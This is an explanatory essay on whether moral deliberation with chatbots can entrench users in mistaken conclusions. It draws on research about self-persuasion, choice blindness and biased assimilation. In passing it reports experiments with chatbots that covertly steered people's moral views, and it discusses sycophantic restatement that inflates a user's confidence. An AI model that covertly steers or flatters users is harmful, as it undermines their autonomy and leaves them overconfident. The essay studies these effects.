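# Could AI-Assisted Deliberation Entrench Users in Mistaken Moral Conclusions?

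## What AI-assisted moral deliberation is and how entrenchment can be recognised

AI-assisted deliberation means working out what to think or do through a dialogue with an AI system, rather than only receiving an answer from it. On a moral question, the user typically describes a situation, offers reasons, reads the replies, and defends or revises a view over several turns. People do this with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and philosophers have also proposed tools designed only for moral reflection. Such a dialogue can help users notice a bad argument or someone whose interests they had overlooked, but it might also make them more confident in a wrong answer and harder to correct.

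For example, a woman might move her mother into a care home without telling her brother, then ask a chatbot whether she wronged him. She starts out 60% sure that she did not. The answer depends on facts she knows, facts only her brother knows, and what siblings owe each other, but the chatbot has only her account.

### General chatbots as moral advisers

Questions like hers are a small share of chatbot use but still numerous. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one set per user. Of the 639,000 conversations that remained, about 38,000, or 6%, asked what the user should do in his or her own life. The paper sorted these into nine topics, including ethics. The care-home question could equally well belong under relationships, which made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so a count of "ethics" chats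 understates how often people raise moral matters. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of American adults online reported significant social or emotional exchanges with chatbots, and some of them had sought advice on important life issues.

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that people who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). A general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources accounted for most of this link. The data are correlational, but they suggest that many users consult chatbots in addition to other advisers, not instead of them. This matters for entrenchment because other advisers can object to a user's mistaken conclusions.

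Some users deliberate with the chatbot, while others let it judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded 1.5 million Claude conversations by how far users delegated their judgement. At the lowest level, the AI helps users clarify their own values. At the moderate level, it acts as an arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". At the severe level, users systematically outsource moral judgement to it. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was severe. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which showed moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

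### The Socratic assistant

In *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, Berber (2025) called all proposals for using AI to improve people morally speculative, and knew of no tool developed specifically for that purpose. She distinguished outcome-oriented systems, which point the user to a particular decision, from process-oriented ones, which guide the user's own reasoning.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposed a process-oriented Socratic assistant, which *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) developed under the name SocrAI. The user gives a first answer to a moral problem, the assistant questions it in stages without giving a verdict, and the user has the final word. The assistant asks what supports a stated reason, what a key word means, and whether two assertions contradict each other. It can also check factual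 claims, compare the user's view with the main ethical theories and common opinion, warn users when they are too tired or hungry to decide well, and advise on carrying out a decision. Lara's version also helps users imagine how other people think and feel, partly through virtual reality.

If the woman said that her brother had never cared about their mother, SocrAI might ask what she meant by caring, what evidence she had, and whether she would accept the same treatment from him. It would not tell her whether she had wronged him. The bioethicist Jon Rueda said in an interview for Nautilus' *Can AI help us be better people?* that companies had approached Lara about the idea but that no commercial version existed. A user can now tell a general chatbot to act roughly this way.

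The case for dialogue rests on autonomy, which Lara understands as self-determination rather than the number of options open to a person. Self-determination requires people to endorse the values behind their actions after some rational reflection, and to have the confidence and self-control to act on them. In earlier proposals by Savulescu with Maslen and with Giubilini, the user would choose a set of values and the system would derive recommendations from them. Lara and Deckers object that such a user need not understand how the advice follows from the values. They also expect people to become even more reluctant to change their values once a seemingly reliable machine has based its advice on them. The argument for the Socratic design therefore included a worry about entrenchment from the start, and offered constant questioning as the remedy.

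Proponents expect users to reach better judgements, learn to reason without the assistant, and act on their conclusions. Lara and Deckers think people will feel prouder of a decision because it is theirs, and Lara thinks conclusions motivate more when they come from personal effort and a demanding debate with an expert. Neither paper tests these predictions on users. Pride, effort and trust would presumably make people as committed to a bad conclusion as to a good one, so the risk of entrenchment depends heavily on whether the questioning removes errors first.

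Lara considers a version of this objection, that a tool without moral commitments of its own would only train people to argue for whatever they like. He replies that consistency, conceptual precision and factual support already rule out many positions. They do seem to, but a coherent position can still rest on a one-sided account, as the woman's may. The two papers also disagree about emotional matching, which bears on attachment. In 2019 Lara and Deckers suggested that users would trust an assistant more if its language matched their personality and mood, but by 2021 Lara wanted designers to avoid emotional matching because it could make users dependent or easier to manipulate.

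### Entrenchment and justified confidence

Entrenchment is becoming more confident in a view, or more resistant to changing it, than the reasons gained justify. Suppose the woman ends her conversation more confident than before, now 85% sure that she did not wrong her brother. If a question from the chatbot led her to reread old messages, and she found one in which he asked her to handle their mother's care alone, she has a reason to be more confident. If the chatbot merely restated her story in kinder, more fluent words, she has learned nothing about her brother, and the same rise in confidence is entrenchment. A dialogue can also give someone a reason without any new facts, by showing her that an argument she had only half formed is valid.

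Entrenchment and error can occur separately, though the worrying case is when they occur together. The woman may be right about her brother but surer than her reasons allow, or she may reason well from misleading evidence and be wrong.

A single conversation rarely reveals which of these has happened. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, make this point about the reasoning of language models and propose a test that needs no list of right answers. It relies on a property of rational (Bayesian) updating, the martingale property:

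E[Δb | prior = p] = 0

Here Δb is the change in belief, and the equation means that the expected change is zero, given the reasoner's starting belief. Evidence may push belief up or down, but the reasoner cannot know in advance which way. If the woman thinks a conversation will leave her at either 85% or 35%, she should consider the two equally likely, because their average is the 60% she holds now. If she can foresee that talking to the chatbot will bring her to 80%, either she should already be at 80% or something other than evidence will move her.

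To apply the test, He and colleagues collect many cases and fit a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. The slope of this line is the Martingale Score. A positive slope means that high starting beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment. They found it widely in language models, across forecasting questions, value-laden questions and reviews of scientific papers. Where the outcome later became known, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy.

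Applying the test to human users would take some care. People who start out underconfident would predictably move towards their own side when they hear sound arguments, which would look like entrenchment. Random error in users' first ratings would lower the slope and hide real entrenchment.

### Four measurements

Studies of human users mostly record one or more of four things.

| Measure | What it records | In the care-home example |
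|---|---|---|
| Extremity | Distance of the position from the midpoint of the scale | On a scale from 1 ("I clearly wronged him") to 7 ("I clearly did not"), she moves from 5 to 7 |
| Certainty | How sure the person is that the position is correct | She stays at 5 but is much surer that 5 is right |
| Persistence | Whether the change survives a delay | Two weeks later, without the chatbot, she gives the same answer |
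| Resistance | How little a counter-argument moves the person | An aunt explains the brother's side and her answer hardly changes |

The woman's 60% combines the first two, because a probability on a yes-or-no question reflects both which way she leans and how strongly. Attitude researchers rightly ask about them separately.

Certainty is also not a reliable measure of resistance to persuasion. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* reports three experiments in which greater certainty made people harder to persuade if their attitude was one-sided, but easier to persuade if they were ambivalent. Someone at 60% may well be ambivalent, so a chatbot that made her feel surer would not necessarily make her harder to persuade. The only way to find out is to test her with an actual counter-argument.

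All four measures can also rise for good reasons. The message from the woman's brother would rightly make her view more extreme, certain, lasting and resistant. To say that someone is entrenched in a mistake, researchers need independent grounds for judging the view mistaken.

### When is a moral conclusion mistaken?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) state in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that correctness is undefined in normative judgement, and Lara accepts that several irreconcilable values can be acceptable. Moral conclusions are still open to criticism because, as Lara and Deckers point out, facts can refute a moral judgement that rests on a false premise. If the woman thinks she did no wrong because her brother was unreachable, but he was at home all week, her conclusion has lost its support whichever theory of family duty is true.

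Another approach, taken by Sharma and colleagues, is to ask whether a value judgement is authentic, meaning true to the person's own values. Those values are seldom clear from chat logs. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they warn that this does not show there were none, since a user who comes to regret a decision may never return to say so. Experimenters have therefore used four substitutes for a known moral truth.

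**Strong human consensus.** Many studies use verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. Others collect their own benchmark. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) had a control group answer eighteen moral dilemmas alone and used its typical answers as the reference point for groups exposed to human or AI influence. Such benchmarks can show that a chatbot, or a person who has talked to one, departs from what nearly everyone else thinks, but not that everyone else is right. Lara and Deckers mention nineteenth-century views on slavery and the role of women, which were once widespread and have since been rejected. The forum's voters also hear only one side of the conflict. Consensus is most useful when nearly everyone agrees, and people would probably be divided on the care-home question.

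**Inconsistency across equivalent cases.** If two descriptions contain the same moral facts, opposite verdicts on them cannot both be correct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote 2,939 forum dilemmas and put them to four models, the newest from early 2025. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of variation between repeated runs. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. This method reveals an error without anyone knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show which verdict was wrong, and it misses errors that are consistent. It also requires the cases to be equivalent. Two reviewers judged that all of the hundred rewritten dilemmas they checked preserved the core conflict, though a change of narrator may still hint at something relevant. The percentages above are for models, but one could run the same check on the woman by asking what she would think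 if her brother had moved their mother without telling her.

**Arbitrary assignment.** *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss twenty dilemmas with one of two chatbots programmed with opposing moral outlooks, then tested them again two weeks later without the chatbot. The final sample was 124 of the 160 people recruited. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that covertly steered moral ratings up or down in five-minute conversations, with a follow-up on the fourteenth day. If two groups start out alike but reach different conclusions, the assignment has shaped those conclusions. Since random assignment has no bearing on what is right, this is strong evidence that something other than the merits of the case is deciding people's views. It doesn't show which group went wrong. Each may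 have heard good arguments for one side of a balanced question, and an individual in either group may have ended up closer to the truth. Designs like these also use deliberately slanted chatbots, so they measure what AI can do to moral views more directly than what an ordinary product does.

**Factual tasks with known answers.** In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 as a chatbot supplied further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Because the answer is known, the researchers could score accuracy and confidence separately and see whether one rose without the other, which no moral dilemma allows. However, the puzzle differs from the moral case because it has one right answer that participants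 could in principle test, and their self-respect doesn't depend on it. The woman has a stake in being innocent, and part of the evidence she needs is known only to her brother.

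## How producing one's own arguments changes what one believes

The Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed would work mainly by asking users for their reasons. People who produce arguments for a position tend to move towards it, often further than people who receive similar arguments from someone else. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and since the 1950s they have studied it mostly as a way of changing minds, for example about smoking. But it could also harden a view the person already holds, so the assistant could entrench users' views even though it contributes no argument of its own.

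### From a question to a changed view

Suppose the assistant asks the woman from the care-home example why she thinks she did not wrong her brother. Answering leaves her surer that she did not. She searches her memory for things that support her answer, such as the weekends she spent alone with their mother or the calls he never returned. She picks the reasons that seem strongest to her, so they suit her values and her situation. She then judges them less critically than she would a stranger's arguments. *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages* (Loman, 2019) explains that people correct less for information from their own minds than for information from outside, and that they feel no urge to resist because nobody is limiting their freedom to choose. She may also want to stay consistent with her reasons once she has stated them to someone.

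Each of her reasons may be true and relevant, but it is a mistake to treat the results of a search for one side's reasons as a fair sample. Suppose she could recall three facts that favour her and three that favour her brother, each of which changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Together they cancel out, so she should stay at 60%. If the question prompts her to recall only the three on her side, and she updates on each, her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5³, or about 5 to 1, which is 84%. She could have foreseen that looking for reasons in her favour would turn some up, and the martingale property rules out foreseeable rises in confidence.

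Users may not notice any of this. Loman describes an experiment in which 131 people looked at an anti-alcohol poster for thirty seconds. Some saw the message as a statement and others as an open question. The question led people to think of arguments against drinking without being told to. Those who saw it also liked the message better and were less inclined to see it as an attempt to persuade them.

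### The founding experiments

Irving Janis and Bert King (1954) asked people how many commercial cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when someone would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some participants gave an informal talk arguing for a given answer, while others only took in the same material. According to Joseph's summary in *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, the speakers changed their estimates more than the passive group on the first two topics. On the third, both groups changed about equally, but speaking tended to make people who had been influenced by the material more confident. That last result matters most for entrenchment because it concerns certainty, whereas most later experiments measured only position.

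King and Janis (1956) asked some participants to improvise a speech on compulsory military service that contradicted their own opinion. Others read out a prepared speech with similar arguments, concentrating on their delivery. The improvisers moved further towards the position they had defended. King and Janis thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it.

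In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) accepted that opinions had changed in earlier studies but found the evidence that people were persuaded by their own arguments inconclusive. They proposed instead that saying something one does not believe creates an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, which people relieve by changing the belief. Their participants spent an hour on dull tasks with spools and pegs. The researchers then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, participants who did not lie rated the tasks at −0.45, those paid twenty dollars at −0.05, and those paid one dollar at +1.35. Dissonance explains this difference because twenty dollars is an adequate reason for a small lie and one dollar is not. If only the arguments persuaded people,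 the size of the payment should have made little difference.

Dissonance probably explains part of how people's beliefs change when they argue against their own view. But the woman defending herself to a chatbot is saying what she believes, so dissonance gives no reason to expect her view to harden. There is still reason to expect it, because people look for reasons that support whichever side they are arguing, and they favor the reasons they come up with themselves.

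Miller and Wozniak (2001), in *Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy*, tried to separate the effect of producing arguments from the effect of effort, which dissonance researchers had linked to attitude change. Sixty psychology students heard a lecture and a taped talk on why subliminal messages do not work, and then wrote for thirty minutes. One group gave the arguments against subliminal persuasion that they found most effective, another outlined the arguments they had just heard, and a control group wrote about extrasensory perception. Afterwards the students rated their agreement that subliminal messages get people to buy products, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They used the same scale to rate whether they would buy subliminal self-help tapes, in what looked like a survey from the campus bookstore.

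| Writing task | Belief, same day | Belief, nine weeks later | Would buy tapes, from six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments they found most effective | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Outline of the lecture and tape | 2.65 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| Unrelated topic | 2.95 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

The outlines were slightly longer than the personal essays, yet writing them changed belief no more than writing about something else did. This counts against effort as the explanation, if length is a fair measure of effort. The difference between the first two groups at nine weeks narrowly missed statistical significance. The instructions also allowed students to take their "own" arguments from the lecture or the tape, so the experiment shows the effect of selecting arguments one finds persuasive as much as the effect of inventing them. It also moved students away from a false belief, which shows that self-persuasion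 can lead people to true conclusions as easily as to mistaken ones.

### Why people accept their own arguments

Anthony Greenwald and Stuart Albert (1968) studied improvised arguments about undergraduate education and found that people accepted their own arguments more readily than other people's and remembered them better. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) gave two possible reasons for this. People may trust an argument because they see it as theirs, or they may be good at tailoring arguments to what they already believe. The first explanation has become popular under the name "ownness bias", which Everyday Psych's *Convince Yourself by Convincing Others* describes as judging one's own argument more valid even when someone else's is effectively identical.

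Baldwin, Rothman and Vander Weg (2013) tested the two explanations against each other in *Examining Causal Components and a Mediating Process Underlying Self-Generated Health Arguments*. In their first study, 76 students wrote or read arguments for regular exercise, and the writers rated their arguments 0.63 standard deviations higher than the readers rated theirs. In the second, with 107 daily smokers, the researchers separately varied who had produced the arguments and whether they matched the smoker's own concerns about smoking. Smokers appeared to judge the arguments more favourably because they matched those concerns, not because the smokers had produced them.

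If this holds for moral questions, the woman's arguments persuade her because they address what she cares about. An AI that has read her account could supply arguments with the same advantage, whether or not she came to think of them as hers.

### Arguing for one's own side

Most of these experiments had people argue for something they did not believe, whereas the woman is arguing for something she does believe. Miller and Wozniak asked whether producing arguments might also convince people that they had been right all along, and suggested an experiment to compare the two cases.

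Greenwald's 1969 study offers a partial answer. In the main experiment, 50 students said whether college education should be general or specialised, learned which side they would have to defend in an essay, and then judged whether ten arguments on the question were valid. He scored their judgements from −10 (favouring general education) to +10 (favouring specialised). Students preparing to defend their own view strongly favoured their own side, averaging −3.87 for general education and +4.08 for specialised. Students preparing to argue against their own view averaged 1.70 and 0.00, neither reliably different from zero. Final opinions leaned towards the assigned side, although nobody had started writing the essay.

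These results do not establish that preparing a defence creates bias. Greenwald noted that people usually favour arguments for their own opinion, so the unusual result is the fairness of those who had to switch sides. That fairness may also depend on timing. *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship* (Little, 1972) reports that Greenwald's studies did not find this fairness when people encountered the opposing arguments just before they learned which side they would defend. The woman has been weighing her brother's complaints for weeks, so a late request to argue his side might do less to make her fair to his arguments than it did for these students.

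Across four studies in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012) had people argue for or against their existing view while trying to convince either themselves or someone else. People who argued against their view changed it more when they were trying to convince themselves. For people who argued in favour of their view, trying to convince someone else had the larger effect on their own attitude. The researchers attribute both results to effort, because people expect to need more of it to talk themselves into something they reject, or to win others over to something they already accept, and so they work harder. This seems to conflict with Miller and Wozniak's finding, but Miller and Wozniak measured effort by the number of words written, whereas Briñol and colleagues were concerned with how hard people tried to be persuasive.

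Briñol and colleagues found that when people argued for views they already held, they persuaded themselves most when they addressed an audience. A woman explaining to a chatbot why she was right is in a similar position, though it is less clear whether users feel they have to convince a chatbot. If self-persuasion depends on effort, a sceptical chatbot would prompt more of it than one that seemed persuaded from the start, so a tool could strengthen a user's view by doubting it. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* (Damen, Müller and colleagues, 2015) offers some reassurance, citing earlier research in which arguing against one's view had more effect than arguing for it.

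### Defending answers one never gave

When someone defends an opinion she really holds, it is hard to tell how much defending it strengthened her belief, because she may already have had good reasons for it. Studies of choice blindness avoid this problem by getting people to defend positions they never took. Choice blindness is people's frequent failure to notice when someone has swapped the outcome of their choice for another.

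For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire with twelve moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. When participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off and exposed new wording. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", for example, but their ratings had not changed. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had said.

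Participants missed just over half of these reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many went on to give coherent, unequivocal arguments for the reversed position. The average undetected reversal moved their answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they did have opinions on at least some of these questions. Even when the original rating was at either end of the scale, participants missed the reversal in 31% of cases. Those who described their moral convictions as generally strong were no better at noticing reversals than the rest, although politically active people noticed reversals of current issues more often than reversals of abstract principles.

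Some participants may have noticed and gone along out of politeness, particularly as the interviewer restated each reversed answer before asking about it. To make correction easy, Hall and colleagues set no time limit, said they had no moral agenda, and afterwards gave participants several chances to report a suspicion. They also counted anyone who claimed to have sensed something wrong as having detected the change. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) later used a similar trick on political questions during a Swedish general election, and participants caught no more than 22% of the altered answers.

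People may accept a reversed answer for a few minutes without changing their minds. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues therefore retested participants later in the session and a week afterwards (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). In the first experiment, 140 participants answered political questions, and the researchers secretly altered some of their answers before showing them back. One group only had to acknowledge the altered answers, while the other also had to give reasons for them. Attitudes shifted toward the false answers, and the shift lasted. It was larger among those who had given reasons.

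This is probably the best evidence that giving reasons can entrench a view. Both groups saw false answers presented as their own, so the larger shift in the group that gave reasons must come from giving them or from the extra time this took. The researchers had picked the position, and participants learned nothing new about the issue. Some drift is understandable, since it is sensible to treat one's own recorded answer as a sign of what one had thought through earlier. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that political views can be stable in everyday life yet flexible once people begin to argue about them.

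Memory may help such changes last, because someone who misremembers her original view sees no change to explain. *Self-delivered misinformation* combined choice blindness with a later memory test. When participants had missed the switch on a statement, their answer on the memory questionnaire moved in the direction of the switch 68% of the time. For unaltered statements, they gave a different answer only 19% of the time.

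The political effects have not always carried over to other countries. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some doubt apparently survives. Choice blindness also does not always make people more extreme, because what they end up defending depends on the answer they are shown. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback led people to see themselves as more open to both candidates, at least for the moment.

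### When self-persuasion is weak or absent

The evidence for self-persuasion is mixed. Loman lists successful replications on topics that include smoking, politics, undergraduate education and clean surroundings, but the study of clean surroundings, by Damen and colleagues, found no overall advantage for people's own arguments over arguments they were given. Little ran two experiments in which people improvised or read a case against their own opinion. Improvising generally changed attitudes no more than reading did, and if anything, the improvisers thought of more objections. He suspected that self-persuasion works best when whoever requests the arguments seems to have benign intentions, a condition that a friendly chatbot would usually meet.

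The size of the effect is also uncertain. Baldwin and colleagues' 0.63 standard deviations is fairly large, and the difference between the personal essays and the outlines in Miller and Wozniak's bookstore survey works out to about 0.8. But the survey comparison includes only 32 people, and small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking. *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020), a field study, found that given and self-produced arguments were about equally good at getting people to follow a rule, but only people who had produced their own arguments came to rate the rule as more important than a control group did. This difference is relevant to a moral tool because how important someone thinks a rule is forms part of their moral view.

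Several conditions seem to decide whether the effect appears:

- **Ease.** A few arguments can persuade better than many, because a reason that comes easily to mind feels more convincing. *Train to sustain* cites research in which one or two arguments of a person's own outdid ten given arguments of better quality. The advantage disappeared when people had to produce many.
- **Importance.** Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, found that improvising a case beat passive exposure only on issues of high importance. Most questions that people bring to a moral adviser would qualify.
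- **A sense of control.** Damen and colleagues had 120 students press keys that either did or did not seem to produce a tone. Students who had felt in control then responded better to their own arguments for a clean city than to given ones (8.26 against 7.24 on an eleven-point scale). Among those who had not, given arguments scored somewhat higher, though the difference could be chance.

Following the common moral advice to put oneself in the other person's place can make people less likely to change their minds when they argue against their own view. Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker (2019) asked people to think of arguments against their own view of a policy, and had some of them first take the perspective of someone who held the opposing view. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, those people changed their attitudes less than people who simply looked for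 arguments. Taking an opponent's perspective leads people to arguments that appeal to the opponent's values, and they find these less persuasive. In a second study, attitude change increased when participants took the perspective of someone who disagreed about the policy but shared their political values.

### A tool that keeps asking for reasons

The experiments suggest that the wording of a question matters more than the neutrality of whoever asks it. "What supports your view?" prompts the user to look for reasons on one side. If the woman answers it several times, she should become surer that she did not wrong her brother, even though the assistant has not agreed with her. The Socratic design might add to this effect because it gives her the final word, which should help her feel in control, and deals with questions that matter to her. Asking what she means by "caring", or whether two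 of her claims contradict each other, does not call for further support, and the research on self-persuasion gives no reason to expect such questions to harden her view. A request for evidence could strengthen her view, but it could also weaken it if she looks for the message in which her brother handed over their mother's care and discovers that he never wrote it.

Chatbots also restate what users have told them. Suppose the woman says that she is fairly comfortable with her decision, and the chatbot replies that she clearly feels she did the right thing and asks her why. This exchange accidentally comes close to repeating Strandberg and colleagues' experiment. She might correct the summary, but the choice-blindness results suggest that she often would not, and that explaining the stronger view would help persuade her of it.

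Catapano and colleagues' results imply that Lara's plan to help users imagine other people's thoughts and feelings could fail if the woman and her brother have different values. Imagining that he cares about being consulted on everything may only remind her that she does not. She would probably find it harder to dismiss an objection that starts from something she cares about, such as honesty within the family.

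Repeatedly asking someone for more reasons might even weaken her belief in a mistaken view. If she gives two reasons easily but struggles to find a third, she may conclude that her case is weaker than she thought. This can happen only if she has to find the reasons herself, and a general-purpose chatbot will readily offer her more.

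## Whether thinking harder raises confidence faster than accuracy

Suppose the woman from the care-home example closes the chatbot and thinks about her decision on an hour's walk, without giving reasons to anybody. Lara expects such effort to make people act on their conclusions. Whether it also improves those conclusions is a question about calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. People who are 85% sure after an hour of thought are well calibrated if they are right 85% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, as often as before, the hour has made them overconfident.

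Few experiments measure how thinking harder affects both confidence and accuracy. Attitude researchers seldom use questions with an agreed answer, and researchers who study numerical reasoning mostly pay less attention to confidence.

### How thought produces confidence

Abraham Tesser (1978) argued that people's attitudes can become more extreme just by thinking about something. In an experiment by Sadler and Tesser (1973), participants encountered a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then either thought about the partner or did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the dislikeable one less, than distracted participants did. They also listed more thoughts that fitted their attitude, but no fewer that went against it.

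According to Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), Tesser's explanation was that thinking leads people to make their attitudes more consistent. For example, someone who finds a partner considerate may infer that he is also honest, without having seen him do anything honest. On her walk, the woman could infer from how rarely her brother called that he leaves the work to others, and from that that he would have accepted whatever she arranged, all without learning anything new about him. Downing and colleagues suspected that repeatedly expressing an attitude, even silently, has a similar effect.

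More thinking does not always make attitudes more extreme. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, found that the effect of thinking reversed when people had too much time. They lost confidence in the thoughts they had, as people do when they struggle to find another argument. An hour of thinking might therefore leave the woman less sure than ten minutes would.

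Explaining why something might be true is another way to become surer of it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility and then considered it more likely. He argued that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they frame the problem, interpret the evidence and search for information with that possibility in mind, without doing the same for the alternatives. If the woman asks herself why her brother might have been content to leave the decision to her, she will probably find an answer and then think it more likely that he was content. People can keep believing such an explanation even after the evidence that prompted it has been discredited.

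An experiment by Sieck (1999) suggests that explaining a judgement can make it worse while making people more satisfied with it. Participants judged how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs shared surface details, and others shared an underlying structure, the basis of a good analogy. People who gave reasons for their judgements rated the matches as sounder than a control group did, but were worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones. People who only wrote down what they remembered of the stories also rated the matches as sounder, so writing about something may be enough to make it seem more convincing. Sieck (2007) traced part of overconfidence to fixation on one option, and found that confidence and overconfidence both fell when people evaluated each option separately.

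People's thoughts also influence them more when they feel confident in those thoughts, an effect Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala (2002) called self-validation. In one of their experiments, people read a message, listed their thoughts about it and then recalled occasions on which they had felt either confident or doubtful. Recalling confidence made people with favourable thoughts more persuaded and people with unfavourable thoughts less persuaded. Briñol and Petty (2003) got a similar result by having students nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test headphones. In both experiments, what made people confident or doubtful had no bearing on whether the arguments were good.

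Self-validation strengthens whichever thoughts a person has. A chatbot's remark that the woman has considered the matter carefully should make her surer that she did nothing wrong if she has mostly been thinking of excuses, and less sure if she has mostly been blaming herself.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

On her walk, the woman has only her memory to work with. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave evidence for both sides to 48 Stanford students, chosen so that half firmly supported the death penalty and half firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. After seeing each study's result, the students rated how far it had changed their views, from −8 to +8. They then read about the study's methods and the criticisms of it, judged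 its quality, wrote an essay explaining their judgement, and rated the change again.

Supporters rated how well each study had been conducted, giving 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that agrees with them and look for faults in evidence that does not. Edwards and Smith (1996) later described the process in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and consequently judged them weaker.

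The students also reported changes in attitude that moved them further apart. The table gives the average changes. Positive numbers mean more favourable to the death penalty. The lower two rows come from an exact replication that Guess and Coppock (2020) ran online in 2014 with 118 people.

| Group | Result: deters | Result: does not deter | Details and criticism: deters | Details and criticism: does not deter |
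|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Opponents, 1979 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 2.86 | 0.22 | 2.24 | 0.34 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.44 | −2.65 | −1.13 | −1.93 |

The 2014 replication of the 1979 experiment gives little reason to blame extra thought for pushing the two groups apart. In 1979, both groups first moved towards whichever result they had just read. After they had studied the details and written their essays, both of the studies they had read seemed to have pushed them further towards their own side, which suggests that the extra thought turned unwelcome evidence into support. In 2014, however, the groups were already moving apart when they had seen only the results, and the details added almost nothing.

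These figures record how much the students believed they had changed, so their views may not have moved apart at all. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarization in how much people said their views on capital punishment had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, however, no replication that compared people's actual positions before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people occasionally moved from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They suspected that the shift came from engaging with the topic, which would make it another case of the effect Tesser described.

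Guess and Coppock think the larger fault in the 1979 design was that everyone read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, supporters and opponents alike moved towards the evidence. This is good reason to doubt that contrary evidence usually backfires. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thinking harder, because they varied what people read, not how hard they thought. People's reports that they have become surer may also matter, even if their answers on a scale have not moved. For example, a woman who believes that a conversation has strengthened her case may be less inclined to ring her brother.

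### When uneven scrutiny is reasonable

Rating a study lower because it contradicts one's beliefs can be quite rational. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is 80% sure that it deters murder. He thinks that half of all studies are sound and report the truth, and that the rest are so poor that their results are a coin toss. If he reads a study that finds deterrence, the chance that it is sound is

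(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

For a study that finds no deterrence, 0.2 replaces 0.8 in the formula, and the chance is about 29%. He applies the same rule to both studies but trusts the one that agrees with him twice as much. An opponent who is 20% sure of deterrence would get the same numbers with the studies swapped.

After reading both studies, though, the supporter should still be at 80% and the opponent at 20%, because one result each way is equally likely whether or not the death penalty deters. Different starting beliefs can justify rating the evidence differently, but in this simple model they can't justify moving further apart. Lord and colleagues similarly thought it reasonable for their students to be more suspicious of a surprising result, but a mistake to then treat the evidence, judged in this uneven way, as new support for the belief that had biased the judgement.

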